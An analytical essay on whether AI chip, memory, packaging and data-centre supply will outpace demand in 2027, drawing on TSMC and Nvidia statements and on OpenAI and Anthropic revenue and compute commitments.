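Memory accounts for a large part of these promises. Nvidia's memory commitments had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Kress said Nvidia was working with all three large memory makers to add capacity, but she did not say how much it buys from each. Micron had more than three-quarters of its shipments to August 2027 committed, but it told investors that it had no "line of sight to when supply and demand balance".

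Samsung and SK hynix also deal directly with OpenAI. In October 2025 the three companies announced that the memory makers would expand production for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. Nvidia also buys memory for the systems it sells into OpenAI's data centres, so its requests may overlap with OpenAI's.

At an investor forum in Singapore on 18 November, Kim Yong-kwan, president in charge of strategy at Samsung's chip division, responded to worries about AI spending. He said neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market, so their debts do not seriously threaten the growth of AI. He called the current investment a structural change and not part of a cycle. In earlier cycles, he said, chip makers built for demand they only hoped for, but now long-term contracts with customers let them see supply and demand in advance, according to iNews24.

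Kim's 8% is plausible for some definitions of the market. iNews24 reports that the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius plan capital spending of $64 billion to $66 billion this year, about 8% of what Kress expects from the five largest hyperscalers. But neoclouds take a much larger share of AI chips. Kress said Nvidia's neocloud partners would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. At $25 billion per gigawatt, the extra 5 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $125 billion, close to a third of its expected data-centre revenue this year. Neoclouds could easily matter less to Samsung than to Nvidia, because Samsung also sells memory for phones and computers.

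The figure answers the concern about neoclouds that Altman raised with Samsung on 31 October, but not his remarks at Semafor about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent mostly from hyperscalers. If the two labs ordered less, Samsung would be affected through its largest and safest customers, even if it supplied few neoclouds.

Long-term contracts are a better answer, especially as Nvidia can afford to honour those it has signed. Its $160 billion of memory commitments equal about two and a half quarters of profit. Micron had few fixed-price contracts in 2019, so Kim has more evidence for a "structural change" than Micron's chief executive had when he used the same phrase in 2018.

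But if chip designers have been too optimistic, these contracts protect Samsung only until they expire. After that, designers with leftover memory would order less, and Samsung would have to find other buyers for any capacity it had added.

The length of the contracts matters as much as their size. Micron's figure covers shipments only until August 2027, and a memory plant approved now would open at the end of 2028 or later. If Samsung's contracts are equally short, they cover the output of its existing plants but not of its new ones. iNews24 doesn't report how long Samsung's contracts last or how much of its output they cover. Contracts that ran to 2030 at fixed prices would largely answer Altman's warning. If customers can renegotiate the price every few months, the contracts would protect Samsung much less, because falling prices caused much of the damage in past downturns.

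### What outsiders cannot see

According to Anthropic's filing, the company can leave part of its Microsoft contract if Microsoft does not deliver certain capacity, and some of its leases depend on the landlord first obtaining permits or finance. A late grid connection could delay a data centre and also release the customer that was supposed to pay for it. OpenAI's contracts may contain similar conditions, but its suppliers have not disclosed them. OpenAI would have to publish much more if it went public.

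Prepayments are also hard to trace, and Nvidia has been giving some customers more time to pay. By August it was waiting an average of 60 days to be paid, which Kress attributed to customers with strong credit making large purchases for delivery over several quarters. Those customers can probably pay, but longer terms discourage excess orders less than a deposit would.

Some buyers have not been publicly named. Coherent, which makes optical parts, has signed an agreement worth about $20 billion with what Duprey calls a major AI company. Without the buyer's name, outsiders cannot tell whether the order comes from a lab or reflects a chip designer's forecast.

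Even if every contract were made public, the conversations with foundries and memory makers that Altman complained about would not be. Huang said Nvidia gave its first forecast for a full year ahead in August so that customers, shareholders and suppliers would all have the same information. TSMC and the memory makers can compare that forecast with what Nvidia asks them for. But they still have to ask each designer who its chips are for to find out whether AMD, Broadcom and Google are counting on some of the same customers.

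## How many chips can be made and powered

TSMC expects demand to exceed what its most advanced factories can make throughout 2027, even after allowing for customers who cannot get enough power or money. On rough assumptions, the AI chips delivered that year would fill between 26 and 45 gigawatts of data centres, while buyers seem to be paying for about 30. All the chips could be installed immediately at the low end of that range, but at the high end about six million processors could not be installed until more data-centre capacity was ready.

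### Wafers

TSMC makes chips on round silicon wafers and names each generation of its technology by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre generation, and 2-nanometre production began at the end of 2025. TSMC gives opening dates and growth rates but not the number of wafers. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, set out these plans on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call:

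| Site | Generation | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, new plant | 3 nm | Volume production in the first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | 3 nm | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further plant | 3 nm | Volume production in the first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | 3 nm | Volume production in 2028 |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2 nm | Yearly capacity more than doubles in 2027 |
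| Not stated | A14, the generation after 2 nm | Volume production in 2028 |

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a generation once it has reached its target, so adding four more 3-nanometre plants is a sign of unusual confidence. But they will add little to supply in 2027, because chips take about half a year to get through the foundry, packaging and assembly. The first Tainan plant will supply data centres late that year at best, and Arizona in 2028.

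Until then, the extra AI chips have to come mostly from existing plants. Wei said on TSMC's July earnings call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that the company was converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and getting more wafers out of every plant. Other customers may also free some capacity. Phone makers are among the main buyers of 2-nanometre wafers, so they should order fewer 3-nanometre ones, and Wei said expensive components were hurting consumer markets. AI chip designers can therefore grow faster than TSMC for a while. Nvidia's sales will roughly double in 2026, partly through higher prices, while TSMC's will rise by 44%.

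TSMC is investing more cautiously than its customers' forecasts imply. It raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, and Wei attributed part of the increase to more expensive machines. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company raised its sales forecast but left the budget unchanged. Analysts expect it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027, 21–45% more than in 2026, while Nvidia plans to raise its sales by 75%.

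The largest planned investments are the least firm. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, and *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported another $100 billion on 4 December. When two analysts asked in July about the timing of the Arizona spending, Wei said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the timing depended on the market. TSMC can slow the programme if demand disappoints, at least until it has ordered the machines.

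### Packaging and memory

Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The size of the processors helps explain why. Chip-printing machines can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, called a reticle. A wafer has room for 82 reticles if no space is wasted. Each of Nvidia's current processors joins two pieces of silicon of almost that size, so one wafer makes at most 41 processors. A one-gigawatt site with 420,000 processors therefore needs at least 10,000 wafers from the foundry.

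The finished package is much larger because it also holds the memory. TSMC now produces packages of five reticles in volume, and a wafer holds at most 16 of them, so packaging the same 420,000 processors would take at least 26,000 wafers. TSMC is also developing packages of 9 and 14 reticles. A wafer would hold at most nine of the smaller ones or five of the larger ones, so packaging capacity has to grow faster than the number of processors. TSMC hopes to contain the cost by building packages on large rectangular panels, which waste less space than round wafers.

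Packaging is still easier to expand than wafer production. TSMC spends only 10–20% of its budget on packaging, testing and mask-making combined, and it can shift more money to them when a bottleneck appears. Intel also offers a rival packaging technology, which Wei welcomed because customers who package elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to count, because its makers generally report sales rather than gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* puts Samsung and SK hynix at about 83% of HBM revenue, which leaves Micron with most of the rest. One gigawatt of processors would need about 121 million gigabytes of HBM if each had 288 gigabytes, as Nvidia's current top model does. Making that much HBM takes as much wafer area as making 360 million to 480 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 23 million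 to 30 million computers with 16 gigabytes each.

AI chips and personal computers compete for the same silicon. Memory makers can shift more wafers from computers to AI without waiting for a new plant. In a podcast the week he visited Samsung, Altman called it "quite terrible" that memory in personal computers often sits underused.

Memory is probably the tightest limit for 2027, with advanced wafers close behind. Memory made up more than half of Nvidia's supply commitments in August. TSMC deliberately holds its prices down, so its lower gross margin is a poor guide to how scarce its wafers are. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% margin, compared with TSMC's 68%. He said customers would not survive a fourfold or fivefold price increase. When an analyst suggested that demand for TSMC's best wafers exceeded supply by 30–50%, Wei said only that the gap was "very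 big".

### How TSMC checks what customers tell it

In July, four months before Altman's warning, Wei described much the same problem. He said he believed every customer told him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". In his view, chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC must judge total demand for itself.

To gauge demand, TSMC starts with its direct customers, the chip designers, who share their product plans and production forecasts for several years ahead. It then talks to what Wei calls "customers' customers", mainly the large cloud companies that buy the finished chips. TSMC compares these requests with its own estimate of the whole market. It also looks at the data centres, including their location, buildings and racks, because Wei does not want TSMC's chips to end up in storage.

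TSMC's checks on the big cloud companies became more demanding over the year. In January it only reported that these companies had arranged their power five or six years earlier, which left its own wafers as the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October it had sent its own teams to the United States to look at construction and power supply. Wei said that the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC also reviews those companies' spending and finances, and after these checks it still expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

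These checks protect well against the simplest kind of double counting. If AMD and Nvidia both plan to fill the same hall in Texas, TSMC sees both requests, and an inspector who visits will find only one hall. TSMC also has little stake in which of them wins, as long as both use the same generation of wafers. A memory maker is less secure, because it may lose a designer's business to one of its two rivals.

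The defence is weaker further down the chain. OpenAI's need for computing power can reach TSMC through a cloud company and then a chip designer, so if TSMC asks its customers' customers, it hears from the cloud company but not from OpenAI. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon could each show TSMC a real building with power, yet each could be counting on more of OpenAI's work than it will get. TSMC couldn't discover this by visiting the buildings. It would have to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how much computing power they need in total, and Wei has mentioned only cloud companies. He may well talk to the labs too, since Altman has publicly urged TSMC to expand.

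Timing is a bigger weakness. A building site in 2026 is good evidence about the chips that will be installed there in 2027, so inspections can keep TSMC from making chips that nobody can install. Inspections are much less useful for deciding whether to build a factory that will open in 2029, because most of the data centres it would supply do not exist yet. Wei forecasts very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

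TSMC also risks giving customers a reason to go to competitors if it cuts their forecasts too sharply. Wei said in October that he had no intention of leaving business to others. Samsung and Intel both want TSMC's customers, and Elon Musk plans a chip complex in Texas called Terafab. DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC* covers talks between the two companies about working together on it, and ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) reports that TSMC is considering plants of its own in the state. On the October call, Wei said that customers were still raising their requests and that he could not tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow.

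### Nvidia's forecast of twice as many chips

On 17 September 2026 Jensen Huang told reporters at an AI summit in Scotland that he expected to sell twice as many chips in the coming year because AI was spreading across industries. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year* that this was well above Nvidia's formal forecast of 70% revenue growth.

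The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia sold twice as many chips and took in 70% more revenue, revenue per chip would fall by 15%, yet its new Vera Rubin systems bring in much more per gigawatt than the old ones. Huang may have been counting cheaper chips, such as the central processors and network chips in the same racks. More likely, he was describing what customers wanted to buy, since their forecasts in August already pointed to a doubling.

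Constantin also illustrates the scale of new customers with the European Union, which plans up to seven AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Together they would take 700,000 chips, or about 1.7 gigawatts at the density of Nvidia's current racks. Nvidia probably sells that many chips in six weeks.

### Buildings and power

By June 2026, builders had started work on only half of the US data centres due to open that year, according to a report cited in ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). Even xAI, which builds unusually fast, allowed 12 months to bring a site to a gigawatt, so almost none of the projects not started by June can have opened by December.

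This need not contradict the good reports from TSMC's inspectors. A count of projects gives a small speculative site the same weight as a giant one, and the large cloud companies that TSMC talks to are the most likely to have secured land and power years ago. Developers can also announce a project, or apply for a grid connection, in several places and build in only one, so some of the missing half may be the same future data centre counted more than once.

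For sites that do go ahead, getting a grid connection can take several years, much longer than constructing the building. Local opposition adds to the delay. DCD reported on 18 September that the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, had voted to pause new applications. The pause hardly affects what opens in 2027, because those sites already have their permits. It matters more for the end of the decade, when the chip factories now under construction will be running at full capacity.

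Microsoft is the clearest public example of a company with chips it could not use. In the joint interview with Altman in autumn 2025, Satya Nadella said he had chips in stock that he could not plug in, because he lacked finished buildings close to power. He did not say how many, but he said the supply of chips was no longer his problem. Smaller companies have probably had the same trouble, since Microsoft is one of the richest and most experienced buyers, but they have less reason to admit it to their lenders.

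### How chips pile up during a shortage

A processor can't run without memory, a rack, cooling and electricity, so whichever of these is scarcest limits the computing power available. Any surplus of the others goes unused, which means chips can sit in storage even while customers badly need more computing power.

The way the industry pays for chips makes this more likely. Sean (2026), in *TSMC's record October*, notes that chip and server makers are paid when goods ship, while buyers earn nothing until a data hall has power. TSMC's sales in October 2026 were 60% higher than a year earlier, which shows that customers took delivery, but the chips may not be running yet. TSMC's own inventory fell from 87 days' worth to 82 between the second and third quarters, but its accounts would not show chips piling up in a customer's warehouse.

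A buyer who has waited a year for chips will also hesitate to refuse delivery when the building is late, because another customer would take its place in the queue. Accepting the chips early makes sense for each buyer, but it leaves idle chips that someone else could have used.

Suppose buyers receive 20 gigawatts of chips in one year but can open only 15 gigawatts of data centres, so they store the remaining 5 gigawatts of chips. The next year they open 20 gigawatts of data centres, a third more than before, but order only 15 gigawatts of chips because they already have the other 5. The chip designers' sales by volume fall by a quarter, which would look like a collapse in demand to anyone who saw only the orders. But data-centre construction is accelerating, and every lab is still short of computing power.

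Storing chips is expensive too. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers account for about $5 billion of a gigawatt's yearly cost, so leaving 5 gigawatts of them idle for six months would waste about $12.5 billion. The owner also has less time to use the chips before better ones arrive. For the labs, though, this kind of surplus ends fairly quickly, because they can use the stored chips as soon as the power comes on. Rents for computing power come under pressure only then.

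### Chips and power in 2027

TSMC could help outsiders compare chips with power by publishing how many wafers go into a gigawatt. According to VectorShift, it declined to do so in October 2025 and said only that customers put the total investment at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's sales offer another way to make the comparison.

Nvidia should take in about $390 billion from data centres in its financial year ending January 2027. Its previous generation brought in about $25 billion per gigawatt, so that revenue represents about 15 gigawatts of chips, allowing for the first Vera Rubin sales. If revenue grew by 75%, it would reach about $680 billion the following year. If all of that came from Vera Rubin, at $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would ship only 17 gigawatts. If half the revenue came from each generation, it would ship 22 gigawatts. If Huang's doubling applied to today's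 processors and the power they use, it would ship 30 gigawatts.

The other designers' supply is harder to estimate. If Google, Amazon, AMD and the rest together supply half as many gigawatts of chips as Nvidia, the totals are 26, 33 and 45 gigawatts.

Spending plans give a rough idea of how much capacity buyers intend to open. The five largest hyperscalers are due to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027, enough for 26 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's neocloud partners added about 5 gigawatts in 2026 and may well add as much again in 2027. Some of the hyperscalers' money will go to ordinary cloud services or to sites that open later, so 30 gigawatts is a reasonable round figure for the total, though it may be too high.

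| Assumptions for 2027 | Chips delivered | Data centres ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia sales are Vera Rubin; sites open on time | 26 GW | 30 GW | 4 GW of sites wait for chips |
| All Nvidia sales are Vera Rubin; a fifth of sites are late | 26 GW | 24 GW | 2 GW of chips wait |
| Half of Nvidia sales are Vera Rubin; sites open on time | 33 GW | 30 GW | 3 GW of chips wait |
| Nvidia ships twice as many of today's processors; sites open on time | 45 GW | 30 GW | 15 GW of chips wait |

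The result depends most on how many gigawatts of chips Nvidia sells per dollar of revenue. Changing that assumption moves the result by 19 gigawatts, while delaying a fifth of the sites moves it by 6. Because each gigawatt now costs more, an investor who assumes that 75% more revenue means 75% more hardware will expect far too many chips. On the first row's assumptions, Nvidia's shipments would grow by only about 13% in gigawatts.

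The last row is the least likely, because Nvidia and TSMC both say they cannot make as much as customers want, and most of the new 3-nanometre plants open too late to help. In the other three rows, chips and sites are within 4 gigawatts of each other. A gap that size could still hurt a neocloud with borrowed money and a late grid connection, but the industry as a whole could absorb it in about two months of building.

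The balance could change more in 2028 and 2029, when the new plants in Tainan, Arizona and Japan are all running and memory makers begin to open theirs. Chip production capacity in those years will depend on decisions already taken, but buyers have yet to obtain some of the grid connections they would need to power the chips. TSMC's inspectors cannot visit most of the data centres that would use them.

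## Whether use and revenue are growing fast enough

In autumn 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of about $130 billion a year. Anthropic's sales are still growing quickly, but OpenAI's have hardly changed since September. Anthropic earns enough to cover the computing bills due over the next year, while OpenAI earns far too little to cover its own. The two labs seem to account for less of the growth in demand than Altman told Samsung, probably between a fifth and a third in 2027.

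### What the two labs earn

Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Two quarters later it took in $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found in the company's amended filing. OpenAI is smaller and loses much more:

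| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.8 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth between the two | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

OpenAI's revenue and growth figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The lower estimate of its loss comes from TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), and the higher one from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The two estimates may differ because one leaves out some costs.

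The two labs grew at almost the same pace in the third quarter, but their run rates have since diverged. A run rate is a company's latest sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and more than $65 billion in July. It reached $71 billion by the end of September, so most of the third quarter's growth had come by July. Growth then picked up again. 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reported a rise of $10 billion, or 14%, in October.

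OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, says this was 20% below what the company had hoped for. The sources blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 and customers who had not increased their spending. OpenAI pointed to its fast-growing advertising business and to new opportunities in cybersecurity.

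A much higher figure circulated for a while. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. On the usual definition, OpenAI would have had to take in $5.8 billion that month, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August together. That is less than it earned in an average two months of the previous quarter, when business was slower. The $70 billion may have included contracts that customers had signed but not yet started paying for. Either way, $50 billion fits the quarterly accounts much better.

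Altman warned chip makers in the middle of these two flat months. He said in the same interview that revenue was growing strongly, which was not true of OpenAI at the time. It could be true of the industry, because the two labs' combined run rate still rose by about 8% in October, with all of the growth at Anthropic.

OpenAI's miss also shows that a supplier can be wrong about demand without any double counting. If OpenAI fell 20% short of its hopes, those hopes were 25% too high, and the error built up within a few months. A memory maker that had seen and believed OpenAI's internal forecast in the summer would have planned for sales that OpenAI did not make. Some of this business may have gone to Anthropic, whose models also need chips. That would help the foundry, but it would help a chip designer only if Anthropic uses that designer's chips.

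### Can they pay for the computing they have ordered?

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which it said cost "significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% as a result. A company with spare chips would not have paid those prices, so Anthropic was short of chips until at least September.

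The next question is whether it can afford the chips that are on their way. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the 12 months to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Nearly all of that is for computing. How fast revenue has to grow depends on how much Anthropic needs to earn per dollar of computing, starting from its run rate of $71 billion at the end of September:

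| Revenue per dollar of committed computing | Revenue needed in the year | Steady monthly growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $71 billion | None |
| $1.50 | $106 billion | 6–7% |
| $2.08, as in the second quarter | $147 billion | About 12% |

Between July and the end of October, Anthropic's run rate grew by roughly 7% a month. If that continues for a year, Anthropic will earn about $1.50 for each dollar it spends on computing, less than in the second quarter but enough to leave a good deal for staff and other costs. This estimate is a little high, because Anthropic will probably rent more computing than it has committed to so far.

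Anthropic could also survive a bad year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion more, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The total would pay its computing bills for three years at the coming year's level.

The bills get larger after that. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. Excluding the first year, that is about $117 billion a year, so at $1.50 of revenue per dollar of computing it would need average revenue of about $176 billion. That is a little more than twice its October run rate, which does not look unreasonable for a company that grew twelvefold in a year. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion, well below the price at which Anthropic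 later went public, already depended on revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic could therefore fall far short of what its investors expect and still pay for its chips.

Anthropic has given no comparable revenue forecast, but it has warned that it expects growth to slow. As of June, according to Kahn, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly two months' revenue at the October rate.

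OpenAI is in a weaker position. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue that year, and between $2.09 and $2.35 in the third quarter of 2026. This is an improvement, but the Wall Street Journal considers the company still far from making a profit, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

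OpenAI plans to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, including about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If spending rises by the same amount each year, it will reach $85 billion in 2027 and $190 billion in 2030. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue went to this spending, revenue would have to grow 8–9% every month from January to cover the 2027 total. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year over five years, which is more than all of the company's customers now pay it.

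Investors can cover a gap between revenue and costs for as long as they are willing to, so the gap does not by itself lead to cancelled orders. OpenAI has lost money throughout the boom while buying more computing each year. But the gap makes a large part of the demand for chips depend on investors' confidence as well as on people using AI.

### How much of the growth comes from two companies

Altman told Samsung that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving large increases in demand. The five largest hyperscalers are spending nearly $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and Colette Kress of Nvidia expects $1.3 trillion in 2027. This seems at first to contradict Altman, since the two labs' computing bills are far smaller.

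AI labs rent computing capacity, while hyperscalers pay for data centres upfront. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a lab that adds $8.5 billion to its yearly computing bill may cause about $40 billion of capital spending, so a fair comparison between lab and hyperscaler spending has to be in gigawatts.

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about $22 billion a year. It has committed to spend $48 billion more than that in the year to September 2027. OpenAI's computing bill would rise by $35 billion in 2027 if its spending grew evenly. Together, the increases come to $83 billion, which would pay for nearly 10 gigawatts at Epoch's cost price, or just under 7 at the $12.5 billion per gigawatt that Anthropic pays each year in Norway. Buyers seem to be planning about 30 gigawatts of new data centres for 2027, so the two labs would use 22% to 33% of the new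 capacity.

These figures are rough, and the labs' share would be higher if they bought more than planned, as both did this year. But the figures are reasonably consistent with Kress's statement that the labs Nvidia supports with its balance sheet would make up about a quarter of its business next year. The figures would have to be very wrong for the labs' share to be close to 100%, so Altman's claim, taken literally, looks wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the largest single sources of growth, but more than half of it comes from elsewhere.

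It is much less clear what "elsewhere" consists of. Google uses AI chips for search and for its own Gemini models, Microsoft puts AI into its office software, and Meta has mostly bought chips for its own apps and advertising. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rent chips to thousands of other companies. Some of the 20 or more gigawatts left over may be capacity that cloud companies hope to rent to OpenAI or Anthropic but have no contract for. Altman would be right to discount that part, because it would be the kind of double counting he described.

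Hyperscalers' own use is also the hardest demand to check. When Anthropic rents a chip, it has decided that the chip is worth the rent. Google doesn't charge itself when a model answers a search, so outsiders have to judge from its advertising sales whether the chip was worth buying. Own use makes a glut less likely to start suddenly, because a hyperscaler that loses a customer can use the chips for its own products, but it would probably order fewer new ones.

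Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital projects in the first half of 2026, but Tully reports that it has begun to buy chips itself for data centres that other companies operate. As it buys more chips this way, some of its demand will no longer appear in the hyperscalers' budgets, and anyone who tracks only those budgets will underestimate Anthropic's demand.

### The heaviest user

To persuade Samsung that demand would keep growing, Altman said the top AI user's monthly consumption had risen from about 100,000 tokens in early 2020 to 100 billion in early 2026, as 박 and 임 (2026) of Financial News reported. That is a millionfold increase, or an average of tenfold a year for six years.

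The starting point was close to zero because OpenAI did not sell access to its models until the middle of 2020. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person would have to read 1.7 million words a minute without sleeping to get through 100 billion tokens. The top user must therefore be running software that calls the model automatically, perhaps on behalf of thousands of its own customers. Altman's figures are good evidence that a single account can now use an enormous amount of computing, which removes one possible limit on demand. But the top user's consumption can rise a millionfold while the typical user's changes very little.

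Even a user who consumes 100 billion tokens a month may not be very important to a lab's revenue. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, that user would pay $1.2 million a year. OpenAI would need about 42,000 such customers to reach its current revenue run rate. Anthropic already had about 250 customers who had each paid more than $10 million over the past year.

The growth in the number of large customers is more useful evidence. Anthropic had 950 customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and more than 11,900 a year later. Most of them seem to be existing customers who now buy more. According to the filing quoted by Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Since total revenue grew about twelvefold, about three-quarters of it now comes from those customers.

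This growth is impressive, but it could reverse faster than growth from new customers on fixed subscriptions. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut back with little or no notice. A company whose AI bill has risen ninefold in a year will eventually ask what it is getting for the money. OpenAI may have seen an early example in the autumn, when its customers stayed but stopped increasing their spending.

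Token counts are a poor guide to the number of chips needed. A small model may use a tiny fraction of the computing per token that a large one does, and the count goes up whenever tokens get cheaper. Revenue is usually a better guide, because a lab has to charge more for tokens that take more computing to produce.

### What happens when tokens get cheaper

Better chips and better software keep reducing the computing needed for each token. If people used AI as much as before, each improvement would reduce demand for chips. Altman argues that lower prices lead people to use AI so much more that demand for chips rises.

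Whether he is right depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose an improvement divides the computing needed per token by a factor k, and the lab cuts its price by the same factor. If the elasticity is ε, then:

change in tokens used = k^ε

change in chips needed = k^ε / k = k^(ε − 1)

Chip demand rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. For an improvement that halves the computing per token (k = 2):

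| Elasticity | Tokens used | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 29% fewer |
| 1 | Twice as many | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 41% more |

Small differences in elasticity matter more when costs fall quickly. Altman has cited a 40-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI of a given ability. At that rate, an elasticity of 1.1 would raise chip demand by 45% in a year, and an elasticity of 0.9 would reduce it by 31%. Average costs fall much less, because customers move to more capable models that need more computing. Anthropic says its agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use more computing than its other products.

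The rule also assumes that labs pass on the whole saving. If the computing per token halves but the price falls by only a quarter, an elasticity of 1.5 raises use by 54%, and chip demand still falls by 23%. Altman's plan to sell tokens at a low margin would therefore be better for chip makers than keeping the savings for shareholders.

Anthropic's accounts show how hard the elasticity is to measure. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so use grew by roughly 52% while prices fell by about 3.4%. Dividing one by the other gives an elasticity of about 15, which is implausibly high. Most of the extra use must have had other causes, such as better models and customers finding more work for them. An economist could isolate the effect of price only if the price changed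 and nothing else did, which hardly ever happens in this market.

If prices follow computing costs, revenue rises and falls with the number of chips needed to serve customers, because both depend on the number of tokens and the computing each one requires. Anthropic's revenue has grown, so it has probably needed more chips to serve its customers, even as its models became more efficient. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's flat revenue suggests that the number of chips it needs to serve paying customers is also flat, though its many free users complicate this.

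People may need years to find uses for cheap computing, as they did for cheap bandwidth after 2000, so elasticity may be below 1 over one year but well above 1 over ten. In that case Altman would be right about the long run, but a memory maker with a new plant could still have several bad quarters.

None of this applies directly to research, which takes a large part of the labs' computing. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The research figure probably includes more than computing. The two figures add up to $12.1 billion, and subtracting Tully's $5.6 billion for the second quarter leaves $6.5 billion for the first, slightly more than Anthropic's entire operating expenses of about $6.4 billion that quarter. Even so, research seems to cost Anthropic more than serving customers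 does. A lab can always find experiments to run on cheap chips, so research can absorb a surplus for as long as the lab has money, but it is also the easiest spending to postpone.

### Decisions that could change demand quickly

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a postponement. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from research on more capable models to safety work. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

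The delay should have almost no direct effect on chip orders. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses it, and it can use chips meant for training to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Even if all the computing it has committed to for the coming year stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would bear most of the roughly $8 billion loss. The delay might let Anthropic rent fewer chips at short notice, which would lower short-term rents before it affected anyone's orders.

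Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models could matter more if it lasts. New models bring in new business, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 shows how quickly growth can stop when a launch disappoints. Anthropic still sells its existing models, so a pause of a few months would mostly slow its growth. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

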